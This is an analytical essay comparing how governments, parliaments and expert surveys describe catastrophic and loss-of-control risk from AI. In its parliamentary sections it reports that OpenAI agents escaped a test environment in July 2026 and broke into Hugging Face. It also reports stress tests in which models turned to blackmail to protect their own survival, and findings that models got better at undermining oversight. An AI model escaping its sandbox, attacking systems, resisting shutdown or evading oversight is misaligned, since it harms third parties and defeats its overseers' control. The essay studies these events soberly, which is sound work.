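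African governments mostly discuss other dangers. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and strategies from thirteen countries and the Union. They rated each country's documents by hand, so the ratings depend on their judgement. All the strategies put a high emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. They rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies "high" on safety, and six of the thirteen "low".

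"Proximate" safety covers harms from existing systems, while "structural" safety covers longer-term dangers such as concentrated power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems with misaligned goals. When African governments discuss AI safety, they overwhelmingly mean proximate safety, especially disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. These are familiar problems with identifiable victims. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped amplify ethnic tensions.

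The two categories are sometimes hard to separate. Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and platform power as challenges, and both could count as concentrated power. The finding that structural risks are "largely absent" therefore depends partly on how Iluobe and Selvan classify such concerns. The finding is probably more reliable for misaligned AI, which they do not report as a concern in any strategy.

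A government's strategy and its leaders' speeches can also give different impressions. Ethiopia's strategy scored "medium-high" on safety, but its leaders' public statements scored "low". Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed used the opportunity frame when he said "our slumber worries me more than AI".

### When leaving out catastrophe is reasonable

The best defence of these governments is that they have little money and less influence. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Africa produces under 0.5 per cent of the world's machine learning and large language models. A ministry that spends its AI budget on diagnosing disease may save lives, but it could do almost nothing to stop a laboratory in California from losing control of a model.

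Iluobe and Selvan reply that AI safety is not a luxury that poor countries can postpone, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all AI risks are distant, but it doesn't show that African governments should pay more attention to catastrophic risks, since these are mostly the harms they already discuss.

Their argument about lock-in is more relevant. Governments are now making choices about infrastructure, suppliers and standards that will be hard to reverse. A few countries are writing the rules for advanced AI, and only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan also cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions. A government that never raises the subject is unlikely to get those tests changed.

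Few governments can prevent loss of control, but all of them could suffer from it and can prepare for it. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Such agents could in principle also attack targets outside the United States. Backups, a way to report incidents and a plan for running hospitals without their computers would help against such agents as well as ordinary criminals. A farming strategy can reasonably leave out loss of control, but the omission is harder to justify in a national plan for cyber emergencies, even in a poor country.

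Omitting loss of control is most serious when the government could affect the outcome. Zambia's strategy scored "low" on safety, but Zambia has no frontier laboratory to supervise. The United States has several, and Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models doesn't mention loss of control either.

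## Parliaments: committees, debates and briefings

Members of a legislature can raise dangers that ministers would rather leave out. A minister who warns of catastrophe will be asked what the government is doing about it, so ministers have a reason to stress problems for which they already have a policy. A parliamentary committee has no policy to defend. It questions witnesses in public and prints their answers, even if they contradict one another or the committee. But members have other motives too. Opposition parties want to embarrass the government, and alarming speeches get more attention.

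Parliamentary texts deserve different weight depending on who wrote them. In a committee report, members of several parties set out conclusions they reached after hearing months of evidence. A speech gives one member's opinion, and nobody checks the quotations first. Politically impartial staff write library briefings to help members prepare for debates, and the briefings make no recommendations of their own.

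### The last of twelve challenges

British MPs heard about extinction from AI on 25 January 2023, four months before company heads signed the one-sentence extinction statement. Two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Cohen asked MPs to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone when someone pressed it. If every country understood what the button did, he said, there would be no space race to reach it. Osborne thought agreements on nuclear weapons offered a model.

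MPs quoted both men that August in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the same committee, which had been renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The report listed twelve challenges, starting with bias and privacy and ending with the "existential challenge", which it introduced with the words "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life". The committee quoted both sides without saying who was right. Ian Hogarth, who by then led the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Joelle Pineau of Meta complained that a focus on such systems "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. The committee also quoted the government's estimate, from a white paper of March 2023, that existential risks were "high impact but low probability".

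Elsewhere in the interim report, the committee was less neutral, telling readers not to see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Only the first of these three claims, sentience, is still easy to dismiss. By late 2026, ministers were describing agents that chose their own methods, and the prime minister was warning about AI that improves itself.

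The committee heard 33 witnesses before publishing its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), in May 2024. The report still listed the existential challenge last, but the committee now gave its own view instead of reporting what "some people think". It wrote that the risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should focus mainly on "the here and now". The MPs were more forceful about reports that the AI Safety Institute had struggled to get access to companies' models before release, which they called "a major concern" if true. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

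### A Lords committee estimates the odds

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee specified how many deaths would make an AI disaster catastrophic and judged how likely one was, which ministers had avoided doing. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), draws on 41 expert witnesses and looks three years ahead. It uses the National Risk Register's scale, on which a catastrophe means more than 1,000 deaths or damage in the tens of billions of pounds. Chin's threshold, by comparison, is several million deaths.

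| Severity | Committee's examples | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Minor to moderate: up to 200 deaths | Cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images, disinformation | The most immediate security risks |
| Catastrophic: more than 1,000 deaths | Biological or chemical attack, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | "Not likely within three years", but possible |
| Existential: a global threat to human life | People hand over control, or AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare | "Almost certain" not to happen within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten |

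The committee discussed loss of control mainly as an existential risk and used "catastrophic" for misuse and malfunctions. The government's main paper of October 2023 did the reverse. A reader of both could easily think that peers and ministers disagreed about the danger when they were partly using different labels.

The ten-year estimate has the same weakness as Annex A's "highly unlikely", because on the government's probability yardstick it allows at least a one-in-ten chance. The peers surely meant a smaller one, because they also wrote of a "remote chance". In their executive summary, though, they called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", which their evidence doesn't establish. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential risk from language models. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the peers that such models were "a piece of the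 puzzle" and that he couldn't be certain the missing pieces would take more than 20 years. The committee found no consensus on the long-term likelihood.

The peers complained that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Yet they wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. So they were less worried than Sunak about extinction but more willing to legislate.

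The committee's most useful contribution may have been getting Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, to confirm that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic AI risk. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of how a catastrophe could happen and what signs would precede it.

In 2024 the committee judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years, a period that ends in February 2027. That forecast has held so far. The committee was also worried about AI agents able to navigate the internet and carry out sophisticated attacks. It wrote that these did not seem to exist yet, though sudden advances were possible. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026, well within the three years.

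### The Lords debates of January 2026

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate on the MI5 chief's warning about AI that evades control. According to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record, he asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban. He recommended the film *Ex Machina* to explain why people might be unable to shut such an AI down. The head of MI5 had distanced his own warning from Hollywood scenarios.

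Other peers gave different causes. Baroness Kidron said AI would escape control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible", and was particularly concerned about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. Baroness Bennett, a Green, expressed "some scepticism" about human-level AI and talked about resilience instead. Days earlier, a power cut in Berlin had affected 45,000 households and four hospitals, and she pointed out that AI also depends on electricity and data cables.

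Lord Leong replied for the government that MI5's warning was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". He said some experts thought artificial general intelligence was possible by 2030, but he did not use the word "extinction", so he neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's first request. When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave developers "a free pass", Leong said the government was still working out the best level at which to regulate.

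Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from the governing party, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He cited treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which countries had agreed in difficult times. Several peers objected (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that AI is much easier to hide than a nuclear programme, and said he would worry more about North Korea or al-Qaeda developing superintelligence first. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted a moratorium but didn't think one was possible in the short term, since the United States would not regulate AI under Trump.

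Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said AI must remain "secure and controllable" but did not say whether the government favoured a moratorium. She and Leong both said in their replies that we "cannot be sure how AI will develop and impact society" over the next 5, 10 or 20 years, presumably because officials had supplied the wording. Between the two debates, a minister also told the Lords that whether superintelligence "is achievable" was still debated, according to Westminster Brief.

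The table applies the six questions to one example of each kind of parliamentary text and to a minister's reply.

| Question | Lords committee, 2024 | Lords Library briefing for 8 January | Lord Fairfax's speech | Lord Leong's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity word | "Catastrophic", with a number of deaths; "existential" | "Existential", under stated conditions | "Extinction" | "Risks"; "transformative impacts" |
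| Cause | Misuse, malfunction, or AI beyond human control | Passive and active loss of control | Companies racing to build superintelligence | More capable and autonomous systems |
| Attribution | The committee, after quoting named witnesses | Experts and official reports, with references | Fairfax, citing scientists and company heads | The government |
| Hedge | Likelihood over three and ten years | Likelihood and timing uncertain | "Possibly as early as 2030" | "We cannot be sure" |
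| Remedy | Mandatory tests; warning signs | None of its own; other people's proposals | A ban on superintelligence | Testing by the institute; regulation mostly at the point of use |
| Main omission | A number for "remote chance" | Opponents of new legislation | Experts who doubt the scenario | Extinction; specific new duties for developers |

### How the Lords Library explains the risk

The House of Lords Library's briefing for the first debate is a good model of a short public explanation. It separates how loss of control could happen from how likely it is, so readers can understand the mechanism without assuming it will occur. Its most severe claim, that loss of control could be existential, is conditional on what the AI system controls.

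The Library's staff treated disagreement just as carefully. They wrote that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. On superintelligence, they cited one article calling for a global movement to prohibit it and another reporting that fears of existential risk were overdone. They also noted that Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and that no such legislation had appeared. They drew no conclusion from this, but a member could use it to question a minister.

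Speakers in the two debates were less careful than the briefing in describing one experiment. The Library reported that AI models had resorted to blackmail when researchers "stress tested" them in "a hypothetical corporate environment". In the first debate, Lord Goldsmith still called this an experiment, but said it was a glimpse of what losing control looks like. In the second, the Bishop of Hereford told peers that "early experimental examples of super AI" had put their own survival first and threatened their programmers. The models were not superintelligent, and he did not mention that the corporate setting was fictional.

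Lord Strasburger also defined misalignment inaccurately, describing misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they conflict with human interests. This suggests that someone or something has tampered with a safe system, whereas the usual concern is that training produces the wrong goals in the first place.

In the briefing's section on proposals, the Library summarised proposals from four organisations that wanted more action on safety: the Ada Lovelace Institute, ControlAI, RAND and the Center for AI Safety. It included no equivalent summary from anyone who thinks new legislation would do more harm than good.

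### ControlAI's influence

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and over 100 British parliamentarians support it. Four peers thanked it for help in the January debates, Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie in the first and Hunt and Baroness Foster in the second. Fairfax called it "a company working in this area". Listeners could not have learned from that description that it was campaigning for the ban he then requested.

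ControlAI's influence on the proposed remedy is fairly clear. Fairfax's call for a prohibition matches its main demand, and Foster asked ministers to acknowledge extinction risk formally and lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence. Influence on particular phrases is harder to establish. Three speakers in the first debate cited the 2023 extinction statement, and Baroness Cass said she could "discard some of my quotes" because peers had already heard them. The repetition could have come from a shared briefing or from speakers reading the same newspapers.

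Some of the material came from outside ControlAI. Baroness Browning quoted the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which wanted safety to cover financial, reputational and mental health risks, and Clement-Jones used much the same list. Cohen and Osborne had discussed extinction with MPs three years earlier, so ControlAI's campaign did not introduce the subject to Parliament. Its main contribution was to turn a general worry into a specific demand that a minister had to answer or avoid.

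### Congress before the incidents

The best-known American hearing on AI took place in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it with a speech in a computer-generated copy of his own voice. The techyes news report *Congress ai hearing sam altman openai* describes a largely friendly session in which Altman supported many of the senators' ideas and favoured a new agency to regulate AI. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

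In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, all of whom took extreme risks seriously. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Senators heard much less from researchers who doubted such scenarios.

A bipartisan House task force of 24 members organised its December 2024 report by policy area. The report has chapters on subjects such as energy, health care and farming, but none on catastrophic risk or loss of control. This arrangement suits Congress, where each committee has its own subject, but it leaves no obvious place for a danger that falls outside those subjects.

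Some members of Congress were using stronger language by mid-2025. At a House hearing on AI and China, Representative Jill Tokuda said a witness's testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was drafting a bill that would require artificial general intelligence to be "aligned with human values". He said neither the American nor the Chinese version should be released before it was known to be safe.

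### Congress after the incidents

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause "catastrophic harm". Moran presented the bill as compatible with progress, saying in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that AI would keep advancing, "and it should".

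A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. The Office of Rep. Casar noted in a letter to OpenAI that the intrusion appeared to have happened several days before the company became aware of it. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were also concerned that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect its agents' activity in real time. A second bill, from a bipartisan group of six House members, may address what went wrong more directly. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

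In August, 19 House members asked for hearings with Altman and Amodei to establish what "failures or potential negligence" had led to the incidents. Three years earlier, senators had sought Altman's advice on how to regulate his industry. The House members warned that such an incident could lead to "a much larger catastrophe", but also wrote that AI threatened millions of jobs, MeriTalk reports. Senator Bernie Sanders separately asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause developing new models.

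The Office of Rep. Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" because the company had not released its logs, but said the reply revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that OpenAI had not isolated its agents properly. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) questioned an outside investigation of the incident. Citing press reports, it said OpenAI had given the investigators data covering only one week. Researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The office called this a "rogue operation", but most of its questions about the investigation would be equally valid without that phrase.

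Campaigners used broader language. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called the incident a "historic inflection point" and blamed "Big Tech" and the lack of binding standards. Members of Congress also held the companies responsible, but there is no clear sign that they took this view from Public Citizen. The letter is dated the same day as the Homeland Security Democrats' request for a briefing, and the Kill Switch Act predates both.

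### Europe and Australia

Members of the European Parliament, who write binding law, agreed their position on the AI Act in June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement. The uses they wanted to ban included forms of biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, which threaten rights through systems that already exist. In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models. Most of its other recommendations concerned workers, creative industries and automated decisions. As in the Commons reports, present harms took up most of the space.

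### Correction or speculation

The case that parliaments made up for executive silence is strongest for the United States in 2026. According to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), the Trump administration said very little in public about the rogue agents, and the president accused Congress of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". Members of Congress asked for logs, explanations and audits. In Britain, peers pressed ministers on extinction in January 2026, but the AI minister did not suggest that he was worried about it himself until December.

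The January speeches provide some evidence for the opposite view, that members amplified speculation. Fairfax told peers that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, but did not explain how anyone could estimate this. Neville-Jones said an AI program had already "escaped autonomously on to the internet", but gave no source. Anyone who heard only those two speeches would have learned little about why many experts disagree. But Tarassenko did explain some of that disagreement, and Hansard prints his speech alongside the others.

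Both accounts assume that legislators are more alarmed than ministers, but in Britain in early 2024 the government was talking about extreme risks and a Lords committee told it to pay more attention to opportunities and immediate harms. Committees seem to be most useful when they question whatever ministers currently emphasise, though they often do so slowly. Peers did not debate the committee's report until 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), four months after the government it criticised had left office.

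## Whether official framing tracks disagreement among experts

In 2024 a House of Lords committee called concerns about existential risk from AI "exaggerated". Less than two years later, Lord Fairfax asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat. Both could cite well-qualified experts. A government that reports expert opinion has to choose which experts to mention and how to describe how many hold each view. Those choices can mislead people about what experts think, even if everything the government says about AI is true.

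### What experts disagree about

Experts disagree about several questions of AI risk, including whether people could lose control of AI at all. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find this implausible, because they think either that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Others think even human extinction is plausible. These experts differ on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

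Experts also disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, considers it effectively zero.

People can agree that a much more capable AI system would be dangerous but disagree about when anyone will build one. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

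Even people who agree on all of this may disagree about how much attention catastrophic AI risk deserves compared with fraud, lost jobs or biased software. This disagreement is partly about values, so better evidence about AI would not settle it.

### A survey of 272 specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. The MIT-led team surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing other participants' anonymous answers and reasons.

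To qualify, participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, recruited through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. It invited 826 people from the database or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America.

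An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. A computer failure that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would still count, though Chin's stricter definition would probably exclude it.

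For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 per cent for 18 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it was still above 10 per cent for five risks and at least 5 per cent for all 24.

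| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure among developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A few high answers can raise an average well above what most experts believe. If nine experts give a risk a 1 per cent chance and a tenth gives it 95 per cent, the average is just over 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. The figures also don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, because the categories overlap and the outcomes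 are probably correlated.

Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, who may be especially worried about their own subject. The order changed when all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI, for example, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among top concerns. There was no consensus about priorities either, as only 26.8 per cent of experts chose the most popular concern, weapons and cyberattacks.

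The experts agreed much more about who should act. For most risks, they assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### How wording and selection move the numbers

The best-known earlier survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI researchers answered it in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes three versions of its question about extinction. The first asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second covered only cases in which people could not control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. The last two cover only some of the first version's outcomes, so a consistent respondent would not give either a higher probability than the first. Anyone who quotes "the chance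 of extinction" from this survey should say which version they mean.

The 1,321 researchers who answered the broad version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. A minister could accurately cite either figure, but the mean, about one in six, sounds much worse than the median of one in twenty.

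*Views on AI Existential Risk* also reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. People who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried about it than most AI researchers, but this may not explain the whole difference. The organisers also added a qualification about AI development being "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later.

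Estimates also depend on how severe an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for much worse outcomes, such as the deaths of 800 million people. The tournaments also included skilled general forecasters, who often give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do.

### How the international report handles dissent

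Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a shared scientific account of AI risk, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government commissioned it, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The writers, led by Yoshua Bengio, have full discretion over the content and do not recommend policies.

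A team of more than 30 wrote the 2026 edition, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers decided which comments to accept. Some panel members work for governments. The 2025 panel included officials from the US Commerce Department and the European AI Office.

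| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries with a nominee on the panel | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| AI companies | No input | Reviewed drafts | Reviewed drafts |
| Disagreement among contributors | Named objections in an annex; disagreement on questions "minor and major" | Disagreement on questions "minor and major" | Contributors "differ on some points" |

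For the interim report, the chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus among panel members and let those who still disagreed record their views. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could reduce the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for more coverage of generative AI's effects on society and of human rights assessments before deployment.

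Neither full edition has an annex of this kind, perhaps because nobody on the panel wanted to object or because the organisers no longer offered the option. The panel's role also became more limited, at least on paper. According to Bengio and colleagues, its members "provided technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition. They have less need to dissent formally, because nobody is asking them to endorse the text. Readers still learn a good deal about disagreement among experts in general, but they can no longer tell whether a panel member objected to a particular passage.

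The United States is the only country that had a nominee on the 2025 panel but not on the 2026 one. The change of administration is a more likely explanation for its absence than a scientific objection. The 2026 edition still had American writers and senior advisers.

### "Some", "many" and "hotly disputed"

Official texts usually describe expert opinion in words instead of numbers. The table compares four descriptions from earlier sections with the closest survey results, though no survey question exactly matched the one officials were describing.

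| Text | Description of expert opinion | Closest survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Main British paper, October 2023 | "Many experts" are concerned about loss of control, which is "hotly disputed" | 2023: median of 5%, mean of 16.2% for extinction or similar |
| Annex A, October 2023 | "Many experts" consider an existential threat "highly unlikely" | The same |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | "Many experts" take catastrophic loss of control seriously | Late 2025: average of about 17% for catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 |
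| International report, February 2026 | Opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" | Late 2025: sharp divergence over catastrophe |

None of these descriptions is wrong. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could fit both of the 2023 descriptions, although they sound as if they refer to opposing groups, because someone who thinks the threat is unlikely may still be very concerned about it. On the government's probability scale, "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent, so the median researcher considered extinction even less likely than that.

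"Many" is also fair. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that roughly 40 per cent of respondents in the survey series that includes the 2023 survey saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. "Some experts" would be equally true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether a large minority or only a handful held the view.

British officials could not have quoted the 2023 survey results in October 2023, because the paper appeared in January 2024. Later writers could have said in one sentence that at least half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent or more, which is much more informative than "hotly disputed".

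### False balance, false consensus and silence

The Commons science committee's interim report of August 2023 came close to false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported, or as answers to the same question, when they are not. It set Ian Hogarth's warning about what might happen with "God-like AI" against Joelle Pineau's objection to how much attention that possibility received, but a person could accept both. The committee also left out the many researchers who thought extinction possible but unlikely, although it quoted the government's view that such risks had a "low probability".

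Official communications can hide disagreement among experts by implying a consensus that doesn't exist. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that the advisory panel, made up of nominees from 29 countries, "backed" the report. This may mean only that the panel helped, but readers could easily conclude that it endorsed the findings.

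News reports of survey averages can create the same impression. The trade publication TechTarget wrote that experts "judged" 18 risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, without mentioning how sharply the experts disagreed. The wording follows the summary by Saeri and colleagues, who discuss the disagreement near the end of their paper, where fewer people will see it.

Governments can also use uncertainty as a reason to avoid a subject. In the Lords debates of January 2026, ministers were asked to acknowledge a threat of extinction and to support a moratorium. They replied that nobody could be sure how AI would develop, which was true but didn't answer either request. They could have said that experts disagree about extinction, explained why, and said whether the government thought a moratorium was justified despite the uncertainty.

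Ministers have a good reason to wait, since acting on weak evidence may commit them to an ineffective policy. But waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society unprotected, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is about when to act, and a minister can describe an uncertain danger without yet acting on it.

### What changed the official tone

If governments were following expert opinion when they became quieter between 2023 and early 2026, experts should also have become less worried. This is hard to check because no survey considered here put the same question to comparable experts throughout that period. The 2023 survey asked about extinction, while Saeri and colleagues asked about a much broader set of disasters. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the international report describe opinion on loss of control as varying greatly, so the report does not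 suggest that the dispute had ended.

New evidence doesn't explain the quieter tone either. Bengio and colleagues found that over the previous year AI models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight in tests, yet governments left loss of control out of the Paris and New Delhi summit texts. A calm tone was still defensible, because experts considered existing systems incapable of causing a loss of control.

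In the United States, the change of government explains the shift in official framing better than disagreement among experts does. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office, too soon for any new evidence to have been the reason.

The British change of late 2026 is harder to explain, because a new prime minister took office in the same summer that the incidents with AI agents became public. The incidents and the institute's letter probably contributed to Narayan's change of tone, but ministers also have to follow the prime minister's lead. The US government knew about the same incidents, and Trump still called the danger a hoax that September. The evidence may therefore have prompted the British government to speak, but it did not lead every government to say the same thing.

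TechTarget argues that governments respond mainly to risks that fit existing security frameworks, and cites Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models as an example. The survey gives this some support, since three of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with safeguards were the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm, and the order addresses none of them. These risks may have scored highly partly because economic damage can reach $100 billion more easily than an attack can kill a million people, and an official could reasonably prioritise preventing mass death.

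### What policymakers say in private

Officials may say nothing about a danger they consider real. The 16 policymakers and advisers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed in 2019 and 2020 doubted that existing institutions could deal with global catastrophic risk. Several expected governments to react only after a disaster, and one compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time to think about anything but the next problem.

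Some interviewees also worried about vocabulary. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to the terms policymakers already use. Another hoped that in a few years he could tell a general he worked on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Officials who are very worried may therefore choose mild wording so that sceptical superiors keep reading.

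Nathan and Hyams recruited the interviewees partly through personal contacts, and some worked on biotechnology rather than AI. All the interviews took place before the Bletchley summit made catastrophic AI risk a regular subject of government communication. The study therefore can't show how common these attitudes are now, but it offers a plausible reason for official language to be milder than the views of the people who write it.

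Nathan and Hyams conclude that familiar terms such as "risk assessment" are more likely to persuade politicians, while the language of global catastrophe may do more to raise public awareness. If they are right, officials who use the same careful wording with ministers and the public will probably leave the public less informed than it could be.

### Should governments mirror expert opinion?

One way to limit selective reporting would be for official texts to reflect the spread of expert views, including the approximate size of each group. The argument for this has four premises:

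1. Most people cannot assess the technical evidence about AI themselves.
2. When people can't assess the evidence, expert opinion is the best available guide.
3. The range of expert opinion contains information that a single estimate or quotation leaves out.
4. Governments have political and economic reasons to choose the experts who suit them.

Most people, including many politicians, depend on others for technical judgements. Governments also have a motive to select experts whose views suit their plans, such as calm experts when a minister wants data centres built, or worried ones when a minister wants a larger testing budget.

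Relying on expert opinion is more open to challenge because it isn't clear who counts as an expert. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Safety specialists know those ideas, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Skilled forecasters have better track records at prediction but may know less about the technology. A government that reported only one group's views could satisfy the rule and still give a distorted picture. It would do better to report each group's views separately and explain why they differ.

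Employees of AI companies are a particularly difficult case because they may know about unreleased systems, but their wealth can depend on what governments and investors believe. This can give them reason to make alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but noted that they had driven recent advances and contributed to research on risk. Later editions have let companies comment on drafts but not write the text, which is a sensible compromise. Safety organisations have interests too, because their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

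Expert opinion is also less useful when a government has direct evidence. If the AI Security Institute has tested whether a model can copy itself, the public should hear the result before hearing how many experts expected it. Some disagreements are about values. Saeri and colleagues suggest that better evidence could in principle settle disputes about who is exposed to a risk, but not about who ought to be responsible for it.

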